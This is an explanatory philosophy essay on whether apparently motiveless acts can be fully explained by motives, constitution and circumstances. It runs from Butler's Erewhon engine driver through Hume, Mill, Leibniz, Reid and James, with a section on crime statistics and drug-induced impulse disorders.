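# Can apparently motiveless acts be fully explained by motives and circumstances?

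## The question and the terms it needs

People sometimes act in ways that seem to serve nothing they want. Such acts are called "wanton", but philosophers disagree over whether any act is truly wanton or whether motives and circumstances always explain acts that look motiveless. Samuel Butler raised the question in his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), using the example of an engine driver who stops his train for no good reason.

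### The engine driver

Erewhon is an imaginary country whose people imprison the sick but send embezzlers to a sort of doctor, because they attribute moral failings to bad luck in a person's character or surroundings. They have almost no machinery. Four hundred years before the narrator's visit (five hundred, he says elsewhere), a professor of "hypothetics", the study of impossible contingencies, argued in a treatise that machines would one day supplant the human race. He persuaded the country. After a civil war that reportedly halved the population, the victors got rid of every machine that had not been in use for more than 271 years. An antiquary gives the narrator a reprint of the treatise, which he translates in three chapters, beginning with *The Book of the Machines*. He admits to errors in the technical terms and omits what he cannot follow.

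In the last of these chapters, *The Machines*, the professor uses the driver to answer the objection that an engine on its rails with steam up cannot help going, whereas its driver can stop whenever he pleases, so the driver has free will and the engine has none. The professor agrees that the driver can stop when he pleases, but argues that he can only please to do so at points that others have fixed for him, or when something on the line forces him to. An "unseen choir of influences" leaves him only one way to act. The strength these influences must have is known beforehand, much as the amount of coal and water the engine needs is known. They are even of the same kind, since the driver works for food and warmth and will stop driving if his masters withhold them.

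The professor adds that a man given motives of the right strength has "never, or hardly ever" stopped his engine "through wantonness". He admits that it might happen, just as an engine might break down, and gives two possible explanations. Either someone has miscalculated the influences on the driver, as when a railway company pays him too little, or someone has miscalculated the driver himself, as when the company hires a man with an unsuspected passion for rivers. In the second case the driver is like an engine with an unsuspected flaw. The professor denies that the act is spontaneous in either case. He says it has "its true parental causes", and that spontaneity "is only a term for man's ignorance of the gods".

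He then asks whether those who "drive the driver" have no spontaneity either. The phrase might refer to the driver's employers or to the gods mentioned in the sentence before. The question is awkward on either reading, because if the driver's act goes back to someone else's decision, that decision needs explaining too. The narrator interrupts to say that an obscure argument followed, which he has thought it best to omit. Earlier in the chapter, the professor declares that only "The Unknown and Unknowable" has a will of its own, which suggests where he thinks the chain of decisions ends.

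None of this is simply Butler's opinion, so the argument has to stand without his backing. In *From Samuel Butler 11 May 1872*, a letter to Charles Darwin, he called the theory that machines will supplant humanity "obviously absurd" and explained that he had worked it up to show how plausible an absurdity can become with a little ingenuity and distortion. His target was Joseph Butler's *Analogy of Religion* (1736), which argues from likenesses between nature and the divine government described in the Bible. In the letter he disowns the prophecy about machines but does not mention the claim that human action follows fixed laws. The evidence for his view of that claim is mixed. His epigraph for the novel, "There is no action save upon a balance of considerations", is a paraphrase of Aristotle that comes close to the professor's position. Yet in the preface to the second edition he calls anyone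 who denies people's responsibility for their actions an enemy who "deserves no quarter". A person can believe both that actions follow fixed laws and that people are responsible for them, as many determinists do.

### Motive, circumstances, constitution

A *motive* is a want or aim that moves an agent to act, whether or not the agent could say so. The driver's motive is food and warmth, even if he tells everyone that he drives for love of steam. *Circumstances* are everything outside the agent that bears on the act, including what others tell him and what he is able to do. For the driver, they include the signals, the timetable and a working brake. *Constitution*, the professor's own word, means the agent's make-up at the time of acting.

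The professor also lists the influences that have acted on a man in the past, "whether before his birth or afterwards". These don't need a separate heading, because a past influence can affect the driver now only through what it has left in him (a habit, a grudge, a bad knee) or around him. Motives are strictly part of his constitution too, but they get a separate name because much of the dispute is over whether the rest of his constitution can produce an act without them.

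The professor is inconsistent about what a wanton stop is. He begins with a man who stops "through wantonness", and a sentence later the man stops "from some trivial motive". But a trivial motive is still a motive. A driver who halts the train to watch a heron wanted to watch the heron. The professor then makes a comparison with a flawed engine, and a flaw is not a motive. Within a few lines he has treated the wanton stop both as an act with a weak motive and as an act with a hidden cause.

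### Four claims that the professor runs together

The slide is possible because he treats four claims as one:

1. Every act has a cause.
2. Every act has a motive.
3. Motives, constitution and circumstances together leave only one act possible.
4. Someone who knew them all could have predicted the act.

All four are in the treatise. The phrase "true parental causes" expresses the first, and "motives that are to drive the driver" expresses the second. For the third, the professor holds that a man acts "as certainly and regularly as though he were a machine", and that even his most daring thought is as inevitable as the fall of a dead leaf in the wind. For the fourth, he holds that the more anyone knows of the past and present, the more of the future he can predict. In *The Book of the Machines* he has already proposed asking "what kind of levers a man is made of" instead of asking about his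 temperament, and he looks forward to the day when a single hair under a powerful microscope will show whether its owner can be safely insulted.

An act may have a cause but no motive. Suppose a train driver has stopped at the same village halt every weekday for ten years. The company closes the halt, but the following Monday he shuts off the steam there as usual. Habit causes the stop. He does not want to stop, gains nothing by it, and swears when he notices. Someone could object that such a slip is not an act, or that an old wish to do the job properly still moved him. Both objections may be right, but they need an argument beyond the fact that the stop had a cause.

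**A motive that does not settle the act.** The driver wants to stop on a bridge and look at the river, but he also wants to be on time. He stops, and his wish to see the river explains why. Had he driven on, his wish to be on time would have explained that equally well. Now suppose that nothing in him or around him fixed which wish he would act on, so that he might have done either with the same wishes in the same circumstances. His act then has a motive, and the third claim is false. The first claim can still be true. In *Causality and determination*, a lecture first given at Cambridge in 1971, Elizabeth Anscombe (2002) argued that causality consists in an effect's deriving from its causes and that necessity is not part of the word's meaning. If she is right, the wish to see the river can have caused the stop without making it inevitable.

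Nobody could predict the stop if it depended on whether a speck of soot got into the driver's eye, and the path of the soot depended on eddies in the smoke. Even if all of this were as rigidly determined as the professor wants, a forecaster would have to measure the eddies more finely than any instrument allows and finish the calculations before the train arrived.

Whether the fourth claim follows from the third depends on who the "someone" in the fourth claim is. The French mathematician Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force and every position in nature at one instant and could analyse them all. Nothing would be uncertain to it. The fourth claim follows for this intelligence, which also knows the laws, but not for a forecaster inside the world. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, mathematicians have shown that no intelligence embedded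 in a world remotely like ours, even an infinite one, could have the computing power to predict that world's actual future.

Successful prediction also doesn't establish that only one act was possible. Regular passengers can predict the driver's stops to within a few minutes, and they could still do so if he were free every morning to do otherwise but never felt inclined to. This counts against one of the professor's arguments. He observes that the older we grow, the surer we become of what a given kind of person will do, and he infers that laws govern human conduct. We would expect this growing confidence if there were strict laws, but also if there were only strong tendencies with occasional exceptions.

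### Determinism and two kinds of explanation

*Determinism* is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together allow only one future. It resembles the professor's third claim, but it covers the whole world and does not mention motives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with a man called Ted, who goes to the fridge for a beer when the football starts. His thirst, the game and the memory of other pleasant Saturdays seem enough to send him there. But they are not enough if an asteroid is about to hit the house or the telephone is about to ring with tragic news, and nobody can list everything that must not happen. If determinism is true, the state of the world in 1900 and the laws of nature together guarantee Ted's trip to the fridge, but they also guarantee everything else, and they are nothing like his reason for going.

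Determinism could therefore be true even if some acts had no motive, as with the driver's hand at the closed halt. It could also be false for reasons unrelated to human action. The same entry describes a world in which particles come into being uncaused, once in a thousand years across a vast region of space, and everything else follows strict laws. Determinism is false there, yet nearly every human act might still be the only one possible. Determinism implies the third claim only if "circumstances" covers everything outside the agent that could affect the act, which is more than anyone could write down. It would include even starlight that catches his eye and was still outside the solar system a month earlier.

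Fatalism is also distinct from determinism, although the professor's mention of the gods makes the two easy to confuse. A fatalist thinks the driver was going to stop no matter what anyone did, whereas a determinist can think that better wages would have kept him going.

An explanation of an act is *full* if the factors it states rule out every other act. "He wanted to see the river" is not a full explanation if the same man, with the same wish in the same place, could have driven on. The professor is sure that full explanations exist, but he never gives one, and his two diagnoses only indicate where to look. A full explanation does not have to explain the factors it starts from. A determinist can explain each state of the world by an earlier one without explaining why the world began as it did. Leibniz's Principle of Sufficient Reason, on which everything has a sufficient reason for being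 as it is and not otherwise, requires that further explanation. Anyone who asks about those who drive the driver is also looking for more than a full explanation has to provide.

A *contrastive explanation* accounts for why the agent did one thing rather than a named alternative. The driver stopped on the bridge rather than in the cutting half a mile back because he wanted to see the river, which isn't visible from the cutting. His wish explains where he stopped even if he might as easily not have stopped at all. But it may not explain why he stopped rather than driving on, particularly if he wanted to see the river just as much the evening before and kept going. The same wish can therefore explain an act relative to one alternative but not another. A full explanation rules out every alternative at once, but it can be useless for a particular contrast. For example, a complete description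 of the world in 1900 might rule out the driver's carrying on without giving the railway company any idea what to change.

### The same terms for a language model

A language model, the kind of AI system behind a chatbot, is a program that continues text. Its weights are a very large set of numbers, often many billions, which developers adjust during training and normally leave unchanged afterwards. When a user types a prompt, the program places it after any instructions from the developer, runs the whole text through the weights, and computes a probability for each word or piece of a word that might come next. It picks one at random, favouring the more probable ones, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. In the terms used for the driver, the weights are the model's constitution, and its circumstances include the prompt and any tools the developer has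 connected. The random pick is chance only in the sense that the weights and the prompt don't determine it, because computers usually generate "random" numbers by a fixed procedure. An operator can also turn off the randomness so that the program always takes the most probable word. Nothing in this description is obviously a motive, and whether the weights hold anything that deserves the name is a further question. Unlike the driver's case, the model's can easily be repeated, since an operator can run the same weights on the same prompt a thousand times. The professor had to imagine two identical cowards to get a repeat trial on human beings.

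### Three views

The professor holds that an act seems wanton only because we don't know the motives, the influences or the man. Others hold that motives don't settle some choices, so more than one act would remain open even if we knew everything the agent wanted. A third view is that an act can have causes without having a motive. In picking, for instance, a person takes one of several options without preferring it to the rest.

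## The view that an apparently motiveless act only shows our ignorance

Several philosophers before Butler held the view he gives his professor, but they disagreed about how much follows from it. Some thought that a man's motives and character make any other act impossible for him, while others said only that these make his conduct predictable.

### From Spinoza to Mill

Baruch Spinoza, a seventeenth-century Dutch philosopher, holds in *The Reading Selection from The Ethics*, a set of extracts from his main work, that people think they are free because they are conscious of their actions but not of the causes. His examples include an infant who believes it wants milk of its own free will and a drunken man who believes he is speaking freely when he says things he will later regret. Spinoza regarded a decision of the mind and an appetite of the body as the same thing described in two ways,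 so no decision could be independent of the appetites and overrule them.

His examples weaken one kind of evidence for wanton acts. If a driver swears that he stopped his train for no reason, we learn only that he knows of none. But the examples don't prove that he had a reason, because a man whose act had no cause would also know of none.

The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of Liberty and Necessity* (1748), thought that the whole dispute over liberty and necessity was about words. He argued that we call an event necessary when events of its kind have always followed events of another kind and we have learned to infer one from the other. He could find nothing more in necessity, even among lifeless objects. Motives and actions go together with the same regularity, and people constantly infer one from the other, so human actions are necessary in the only sense he thought the word had.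 He called chance "a mere negative word". He defined liberty as the power to act or not to act as we choose, which everyone has except a prisoner in chains.

Someone might try to refute Hume by deliberately doing something pointless, such as raising an arm to show that he can. Hume replies in a note that the motive is then the wish to show one's liberty. This is a good answer to anyone who sets out to act without a motive, but it doesn't explain the pointless act of someone who had no wish to prove anything.

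Arthur Schopenhauer took a stricter view in an essay on the freedom of the will, which won a prize from the Royal Norwegian Society of Sciences in 1839. He defined a motive as a cause that works through a knowing mind, and thought that a man can no more get up from his chair without a motive than a billiard ball can move before something hits it. How a man responds to a motive depends on his character, which Schopenhauer believed to be inborn and unchangeable. He imagined a man in the street at six in the evening who tells himself that he could go to the theatre, climb a tower to see the sunset, or run out of the gate and never return, but that he is choosing just as freely to go home to his wife. Schopenhauer agreed that the man could do any of these things if he willed it, but held that at that moment he could will only one of them. He allowed freedom only to the will as it is in itself,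 outside the world of experience.

Schopenhauer therefore accepts the professor's second and third claims, that every act has a motive and that motives and character together leave only one act possible. He also holds that the strongest motive necessarily prevails. This is uninformative unless we can identify the strongest motive before we see which one prevails. The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid had already called it circular to judge a motive's strength by whether it prevails.

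John Stuart Mill argued in *A System of Logic* (1843) that if we knew a person thoroughly, and knew every inducement acting on him, we could predict his conduct as certainly as any physical event. But he denied that this amounts to compulsion, and he wanted philosophers to stop using the word "necessity" because it suggests an irresistible force. A man without air will certainly die, but an antidote or a stomach pump can save a man who has swallowed poison. Mill thought human actions were like the poisoning, because outside some cases of mania no single motive is so strong that another could not counteract it. He added that we don't feel less free because our friends are certain how we will act, and that we may even resent their doubt, as a cashier might if they thought he could steal from the till.

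The disagreement with Schopenhauer is sharpest over character. Mill thought that a person partly forms his own character, since his desire to change it is one of the circumstances that shape it. A follower of the reformer Robert Owen might reply that this desire also comes from circumstances. "Most true", Mill answers, and he says it probably comes from the person's experience of the painful results of his earlier character. Mill is still a determinist about action, and he grants that nothing could have happened otherwise unless something capable of preventing it had taken place, which is close to the professor's third claim. But he rejects the picture of a man dragged along by his motives, and the fatalist's conclusion that effort is useless.

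Mill also widened the notion of a motive to include desires formed by habit. A drinker may go on drinking after it has stopped giving him pleasure, because long habit has made him desire the act itself. On Mill's account, his drinking has a motive even though he gains nothing from it.

### The dust in the clock

Hume admits that some actions "seem to have no regular connexion with any known motives", and he compares them to irregular events in nature. When a clock stops, a peasant can say only that it does not usually go right. A craftsman knows that the spring or pendulum always acts on the wheels in the same way, and he finds a grain of dust that has stopped the movement. Physicians reason similarly when a medicine fails, since they know that the body is a complicated machine with many hidden powers. From such cases philosophers conclude that every cause is connected with its effect by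 the same necessity, and that any apparent uncertainty comes from a hidden opposing cause. Hume argues that, to be consistent, they must conclude the same about people. If an obliging man gives a peevish answer, the hidden cause may be that he has toothache or has not dined.

The argument gives us a good reason to keep looking for causes. Many acts that seemed senseless have turned out to have them, and we can sometimes test a proposed cause. The craftsman can remove the dust and see whether the clock runs, and we could give the peevish man his dinner and see whether his mood improves. But the conclusion also covers acts for which nobody has found a cause. Hume concedes that sometimes neither the agent nor anyone else can account for an action. He attributes such actions to the inconstancy of human character rather than counting them against his principle, and compares them with the weather,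 which we suppose to follow steady principles that we cannot easily discover. That may be right, but the evidence for it comes entirely from cases in which someone did find a cause.

Hume's examples also fit the first of the professor's claims better than the second. Toothache helps cause the man's peevish answer, but it is part of his constitution at the time, not something he wants or aims at, and he may gain nothing by snapping at his friend. If hidden causes of this kind explain most odd behaviour, it remains open whether every act has a motive.

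### The gaoler and the walls

A second argument starts from how much we rely on one another. Hume describes a prisoner with neither money nor influence who wants to escape. He sees that the gaoler is no more likely to give way than the walls, and chooses to work on the stone and iron. When his guards take him to the scaffold, he foresees his death as certainly from their loyalty as from the axe. He follows the chain of events from the soldiers' refusal to let him go, to the executioner's movements, to his own beheading, and feels no difference between the links that are human choices and those that are not.

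In *The Machines*, the professor makes the same appeal more broadly. He claims that nobody would plough or sow without believing that the future is fixed, and that people who thought the same conditions could lead to different results would speculate instead of working.

Like the regular passengers who can predict the driver's stops, the prisoner and the farmer need only good odds. The prisoner would be wise to work on the bars even if one gaoler in a hundred took pity on such men for no discoverable reason, and farmers sow knowing that some harvests fail. Hume nearly admits this. He is confident that an honest and wealthy friend will not stab him for his silver inkstand. When an objector suggests that a sudden frenzy might seize the friend, Hume replies that a sudden earthquake might bring down the house. This makes the friend as predictable as the house, but it leaves both uncertain. Hume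 then turns to a safer prediction, that the friend will not hold his hand in the fire until it is consumed.

The gaoler is also a convenient example because his wages, his orders and the fear of punishment all give him reason to keep the door locked, and a penniless prisoner can offer him nothing to open it. Wanton acts are more likely where little is at stake. The prisoner can be sure that the door will stay locked and still have no idea whether the gaoler will whistle on the stairs. Success in predicting strongly motivated acts is therefore weak evidence about acts with slight motives or none.

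If "necessity" means only regular conjunction and the inference we draw from it, as Hume holds, our reliance on other people largely establishes it. But this does not establish the professor's claim that only one act was possible. Hume would say that there is no stronger notion to establish, and he challenges his opponents to define a cause without including a necessary connection to its effect. One answer is Anscombe's account, on which an effect derives from its cause and may do so without necessity. Hume would object to this, since he dismisses definitions such as "that which produces any thing" on the ground that producing is just another word for causing.

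### The two cowards

In *The Machines*, the professor acknowledges that people seem less regular than chemicals. Friends have told him that fire will always make dry shavings blaze if there is plenty of oxygen, but that a coward who meets something terrifying will not always run away. He asks them to imagine two identical cowards who meet two identical terrifying things. He thinks nearly everyone would expect the cowards to run away in exactly the same way, even if the two events were a thousand years apart. In his view, human conduct looks irregular only because no two people are ever exactly alike and the smallest difference may change the outcome.

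This states the professor's thesis clearly but gives no independent reason to believe it. His opponent holds that two people could be alike in every respect, and in the same circumstances, and still act differently. Saying that most people would expect otherwise only reports that most people agree with the professor. Nobody has observed such a pair, and by the professor's own account nobody ever will, since human combinations "are never identically repeated".

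Using a coward as the example also makes the expectation seem more secure than it is. We call a man a coward because he tends to run, so we would expect both men to run even if each had only a strong tendency to do so. Suppose two identical walkers come to identical forks in the road, and neither cares which path he takes. It is much less obvious that they must take the same path. It is also not a truth of logic that exactly similar things behave alike. On the usual understanding of quantum physics, two radium atoms can be alike in every respect and decay centuries apart. Physicists still dispute that understanding, and it may have no bearing on human choices, but the professor cannot take the principle for granted.

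### The yearly totals of crimes and suicides

Nineteenth-century writers added an argument from statistics. The Belgian statistician Adolphe Quetelet found that the numbers of crimes and suicides stayed much the same from year to year, and he inferred that society has deterministic laws. He called the study of these laws social physics. Information Philosopher's *Henry Thomas Buckle* describes Buckle, an English historian, as Quetelet's follower. Buckle had anticipated the professor's two diagnoses by fifteen years. He wrote that if he failed to predict what a man he knew well would do, he had to suppose either that he had some of the man's circumstances wrong or that he had not studied the man's mind enough. In a passage on suicide from his *History of Civilization in England* (1857), which Today in Science History reproduces, he claims that the "larger law" behind the totals is irresistible,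 and that neither the love of life nor the fear of another world can check it.

Mill explains the reasoning more carefully in a later chapter of *A System of Logic*. The murder rate in a large country varies very little from year to year, and so does the proportion of murders committed with each kind of weapon. Even the proportion of letters posted in London and Paris that people forget to address stays nearly constant. Mill says that every murder has general causes, such as the country's education, economy and morals, and special causes, such as the murderer's temperament, companions and temptations. The special causes balance out across a whole country, and the general ones hardly change within a year. So if invariable laws govern human actions, the murder rate should be nearly constant. It is, and Mill calls this "a brilliant confirmation of the general theory".

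A successful prediction supports a theory only to the extent that rival theories would have led us to expect something else, and in this case they would not. Imagine a country of a million people in which each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of committing a murder in any given year. The chances are independent, and nothing about a person or his situation settles whether he will do it. The expected number of murders is

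1,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 100.

The standard deviation, which measures how far the yearly totals typically stray from that average, is

√(1,000,000 × 1/10,000 × 9,999/10,000) ≈ 10.

The country will have between 90 and 110 murders in about two years out of three, and between 80 and 120 in about nineteen out of twenty. With ten million people, the average would be 1,000 and the standard deviation about 32, so the typical variation would fall from 10 per cent of the total to about 3 per cent. The totals are steady, and become steadier as the population grows, even though determinism is, by assumption, false of every person in the country.

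People don't need to have equal chances. If their chances are *p*₁, *p*₂, and so on, and one person's act doesn't affect another's, the average total is the sum of all the *p*'s. The square of the standard deviation is the sum of all the terms *p*(1 − *p*), which can never be larger than the average. A population that averages 100 murders a year will therefore have a standard deviation of 10 or less, even if some people are much more likely to kill than others.

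Determinism doesn't guarantee steady totals. If newspaper reports of one murder reliably provoked others, the number of murders could double from one year to the next even though every murder had strict causes. Mill himself lists a notorious incident that works on people's imaginations among the things that might disturb the average. The totals stay steady because many people act mostly independently of one another, which can be true whether or not anything determines what each of them does.

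Totals that varied far less than independent chances would produce would be more interesting. If our imaginary country had between 98 and 102 murders every year, we might suspect that something was keeping the total near 100. Buckle's irresistible law seems to be something of this sort. Mill rejects the idea as absurd, because it implies that if one murderer had held back, some innocent person would have had to take his place. But in his own argument Mill says only that the variation is small and gives no yearly counts, so a reader cannot compare it with what chance would produce. He also concedes that the totals don't show how much influence the special causes have. If so, the totals can't show that those causes settle each case.

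The statistics count against the idea that free choices follow no pattern at all, since there would then be no reason to expect steady totals. But they give little support to the view that every act has a motive. The people who posted letters without an address did not want to forget the address, yet the number of such letters was as steady as the number of murders.

### An unsuspected flaw

Medical research supports the professor's view better than any of these arguments, because medical researchers have found something very like the driver's unsuspected passion for rivers. Parkinson's disease impairs movement by damaging a brain pathway that uses the chemical messenger dopamine. Doctors often treat it with dopamine agonists, drugs that stimulate the brain's dopamine receptors. Some patients who take them develop impulse control disorders and begin to gamble compulsively, shop or eat without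 restraint, or pursue sex in ways they did not before. *Impulse control disorders and dopamine agonists* (Martins, Faria and colleagues, 2021) explains that the drugs also act on the brain's reward pathways, which play a role in addiction. *Impulse control disorder in Parkinson's disease* (Varandas Rodrigues and Pereira, 2026) likewise links the disorders to the stimulation of receptors in the mesolimbic pathways, which form part of the reward system.

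In *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder*, Binck, Pauly and colleagues (2020) examined 470 people with Parkinson's disease in Luxembourg. Of the 253 who took dopamine agonists, 15.4 per cent screened positive for an impulse control disorder, compared with 6.9 per cent of the 217 who did not take them. The researchers followed 156 patients for two years and found that the disorders became more frequent among those on the drugs.

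These patients were not assigned their drugs at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Two findings make the drug a more likely cause. *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson's disease with impulse control disorders* (2020), a Spanish study of 613 patients and 179 people without the disease, found that the risk rose with the dose. *Increased prevalence of impulse control disorder symptoms in endocrine diseases* (2020), by Beccuti, Guaraldi and colleagues, found more of these symptoms in people who took dopamine agonists for hormonal disorders, which suggests that Parkinson's disease alone is not responsible.

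Martins and colleagues report that estimates of how common the problem is range from 2.6 to 34.8 per cent of Parkinson's patients. In a European survey, *The Parkinson's Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study* (2021), about 45 per cent of patients reported at least one such behaviour, though only 4.2 per cent reported pathological gambling. The rates presumably depend largely on what researchers count and how they ask, so comparing groups within one study is more informative than any single rate. In the PRISM survey, too, patients on the drugs reported each of these behaviours more often than patients who had never taken them.

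Suppose that a careful retired clerk starts to lose his savings on slot machines a few months after he begins taking one of these drugs. His motive is that he wants to gamble, perhaps more than he has ever wanted anything, and this desire very probably has a chemical origin. The drug was at first one of his circumstances, but it altered his constitution once he took it. His family can think of nothing in his life that would account for the gambling, so they see it as pure wantonness. They have miscalculated the man, which is almost exactly the professor's second diagnosis.

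However, the diagnosis falls well short of a full explanation. About 85 per cent of the patients in Luxembourg who took the drugs did not screen positive, so the prescription cannot by itself explain why the clerk gambles and another patient on the same tablets does not. The drug is not necessary either, since the percentages that Binck and colleagues report imply that about 15 of the roughly 54 positive screens were among patients who took no agonist.

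Other facts about a patient improve the prediction. In the Spanish study, patients with these disorders were more likely to have had similar problems before and to have been impulsive before they fell ill, and they had developed Parkinson's disease younger. A smaller Brazilian study of 90 patients, *Prevalence and clinical characteristics of impulse control disorder* (2026), also links susceptibility to particular risk factors. Such facts can help a doctor decide whom to watch more closely, but they only change the odds and don't show which patients will develop a disorder. Someone who knew only which of the Luxembourg patients took the drugs would have predicted the screening results most accurately by guessing "no" for every patient.

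## The view that some choices are not settled by any motive

The clerk who lost his savings had a motive, even though his family could not see it. A motive that settles the choice is harder to find when a person has no reason to prefer either of two options, or has strong reasons for both. Several philosophers have concluded that in such cases the person's motives do not determine which option they choose.

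### Leibniz and Clarke

Leibniz argued about this with Samuel Clarke, an English theologian and ally of Isaac Newton, in letters from 1715 and 1716 that were largely about space. Clarke thought that space was real and the same everywhere, so God could have swapped two identical particles of matter without making the world better or worse. If so, God put each particle where it is simply because he willed it. Leibniz, in *Mr. Leibnitz's Fourth Paper*, calls a will without any motive "a Fiction" and concludes that if two things cannot both exist and are equally good, God will produce neither. He also rejected motiveless choice in people, describing choice without a reason as "absolutely chimerical, even in creatures" in the extract headed *From Leibniz's third letter to Clarke*.

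*Dr. Clarke's Fourth Reply* objects that Leibniz treats motives like weights on a pair of scales. Scales are passive and cannot move when the weights are equal, but an intelligent being can move itself, sometimes on strong motives, sometimes on weak ones, and sometimes when the options are entirely indifferent. It may also have a good reason to act but no reason to act in one way rather than another. For example, God might have good reasons for wanting two equal cubes of matter to exist, and he would then have to put one behind the other, though it would not matter which.

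Leibniz, in *Mr. Leibnitz's Fifth Paper*, replies that Clarke has separated the mind from its motives, as if they pressed on it from outside. For Leibniz, motives include all the mind's dispositions to act voluntarily, among them its passions and the traces of earlier impressions. A mind that preferred a weaker inclination to a stronger one would be acting against itself. His position is hard to refute, but only because he uses "motive" so broadly that much of what we would call a man's constitution becomes a motive by definition.

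Leibniz also argues that every act is a particular act, so anyone with a sufficient reason to do something must also have a sufficient reason to do it in a particular way. Clarke, in *Dr. Clarke's Fifth Reply*, says this begs the question, because Leibniz's only ground for denying that two ways of acting could be equally good is that his own principle would otherwise fail. Clarke adds that God's choice between the two mirror-image arrangements of particles would not be "a Will without Motive", because God's reasons for creating the particles would also be a motive for choosing one arrangement or the other. Clarke therefore accepts that the choice has a motive, but denies that the motive explains why God chose one arrangement rather than the other.

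Leibniz died in November 1716 without answering this last reply. The hymn writer Isaac Watts later took a position like Clarke's. Watts held that God has good reasons to create a world, but that his reason for creating this one rather than another equally fit comes only from himself, and "his own good pleasure is a sufficient reason". Watts keeps Leibniz's phrase, but God's good pleasure would have been an equally sufficient reason to create the other world.

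Leibniz says that motives "incline without necessitating", meaning that a different act would involve no contradiction. But he also says that the outcome is certain and infallible. Given the driver's motives, in Leibniz's broad sense of the word, the driver will never in fact do anything else, which is all the professor in *Erewhon* needs for his third claim.

### Buridan's ass

A hungry ass stands halfway between two equal bundles of hay. If it can move only when it has a stronger motive to go one way than the other, it will starve. The example is named after Jean Buridan, a fourteenth-century French philosopher, although nobody has found it in his writings.

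Leibniz answered in his *Theodicy* (1710) that the case could never arise, because no line through the middle of the ass would divide the universe into two matching halves. He made a similar point to Clarke with a story about a gentleman in the garden of Herrenhausen who thought he could find two leaves exactly alike. Princess Sophia challenged him to do it, and he searched for a long time without finding any.

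No two bundles of hay are exactly alike either, but the ass may not care about the difference or even be able to detect it. Suppose a slight draught on its right ear makes it turn left. The draught helps cause the turn, but the ass did not turn left to get anything that only the left-hand bundle offered. Leibniz's observation that no two leaves are exactly alike is therefore a reason to expect a cause for every choice between apparent equals, but it shows that every such choice has a motive only if we call every such influence a motive.

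The ass is not a problem for a determinist, because the professor's third claim covers circumstances as well as motives, and a draught is a circumstance. It is a problem only for someone who thinks that the motive alone must settle which bundle the ass eats.

### Reid's two hundred shillings

Thomas Reid thought that people make choices like the ass's every day. In *The Liberty of Moral Agents*, the fourth of his *Essays on the Active Powers of Man* (1788), he describes a man who has to pay a shilling and has two hundred, all worth the same to him and to the person he is paying. Reid thinks it would be ridiculous to say that the man could not pay. Reid adds that he himself does many trifling things every day without being conscious of any motive, even when he reflects carefully.

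Leibniz might say that Reid had a motive he was not aware of. *Human Motivation in Thomas Reid* quotes Reid calling this "an arbitrary supposition without any evidence". Reid also compares it to claiming that an argument he never thought of had convinced him. The comparison is fair for reasons but less so for inclinations, since a man may always choose the seat nearest the door and realise only years later that he dislikes feeling shut in. Still, Reid is right that anyone who insists on a hidden motive for taking one shilling rather than another should have some evidence for it, because the person's thumb may simply have touched that coin first.

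Reid's larger claim is that people themselves decide what to do after considering their motives, and that motives do not push them into acting at all. He compares motives to advice, which would be pointless if the person receiving it could not choose whether to follow it. He also compares contrary motives to lawyers on opposite sides of a case. The verdict does not show that the winning lawyer was the more powerful speaker, because the judge decides the case.

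But why does the man follow one piece of advice and not another? According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Reid*, Leibniz thought that the man would need a further motive for choosing between his motives, then another for choosing that one, and so on without end. The entry suggests that Reid could answer that deliberation stops once the man has judged what he ought to do, and that no further motive explains whether he then does it. This avoids the regress, but if two men reach the same judgment and only one acts on it, Reid can say that each man caused what he did, but not why they acted differently.

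### Does the strongest motive always win?

Reid's best-known objection is to the principle that the strongest motive always prevails. He accepts that when two motives differ only in size, as two bribes might, the larger is the stronger. But he asks how anyone can compare motives of different kinds, such as money and fame. If the strongest motive is simply whichever one prevails, the principle is a tautology, and nothing follows from it.

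He proposes two tests of a motive's strength that do not depend on which motive a person acts on. Among appetites and passions, which he calls animal motives, the stronger is the one that takes more effort to resist. Among rational motives, it is the one that best serves our duty and real happiness. By either test, he says, people sometimes act against the strongest motive. A sentry who stays awake through the night resists the urge to sleep, which is the stronger motive by the first test, while one who lies down and sleeps acts against the motive that reason favours.

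Determinists can reply that there is a better measure. In *The Division of Motives, Into Rational and Animal*, a chapter of his *Outlines of Moral Science* (1852), the American theologian Archibald Alexander accepts Reid's distinction between rational and animal motives but maintains that people compare the force of the two kinds every day. Mill gives a sharper answer in *An Examination of Sir William Hamilton's Philosophy* (1865). He points out that "the heavier of two weights" means only the one that will lift the other. Saying that the heavier weight will lift the lighter is still informative, because it implies that the same weight will do so every time.

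Suppose the railway company pays the driver a bonus for arriving on time. On Monday he gives up a one-shilling bonus to stop and look at the river, but on Tuesday he drives on to earn two. If his motives keep the same strength, he should also drive on when the company offers three shillings on Wednesday. This prediction uses his earlier choices to measure his wish to see the river, and it could turn out to be wrong. Reid had objected that the comparison of motives with weights assumes what the determinist has to prove, that motives are the only causes of action. But anyone can check the prediction about Wednesday without assuming that.

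This gives the principle content, but it also means that the principle could be false. The driver might stop on Wednesday after all. A determinist could then say that the driver's wish to see the river had grown stronger overnight, and that might be true. But if the only evidence for the change is that he stopped, the argument is circular again. Economists have formal tests for whether a person's choices are consistent enough to fit such a measure.

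Even a long run of correct predictions would not refute Reid. He agrees that we can infer people's actions from their motives with great probability, though never with certainty. He says free people would usually choose what pleases them most or what seems best for them in the long run, as people in fact do.

### James's two streets

The example of the man with the shillings shows at most that his motives do not settle which coin he takes. Something else, such as the position of his thumb, may still settle it. The American philosopher William James went further, arguing that nothing settles some choices in advance. In *The Dilemma Of Determinism*, a lecture he gave at Harvard in 1884, he tells his audience that he could walk home by either Divinity Avenue or Oxford Street. He asks them to imagine that he takes Divinity Avenue, and that the powers governing the universe then wipe out the last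 ten minutes and put him back at the door of the hall, with everything as before. This time he takes Oxford Street.

A determinist must say that one of these walks was impossible. James challenges the determinist to tell which one by looking at them, since either walk, once James had taken it, would have seemed to follow naturally from what came before. He also denies that a choice made by chance would be irrational. In his view, calling an event "chance" means only that nothing earlier guaranteed it, and the event itself may still be sensible.

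After someone has acted, we can often find a good motive for what he did, but it is a common mistake to conclude from this that he could not have done anything else. In James's example, we would have found a good motive whichever street he had taken.

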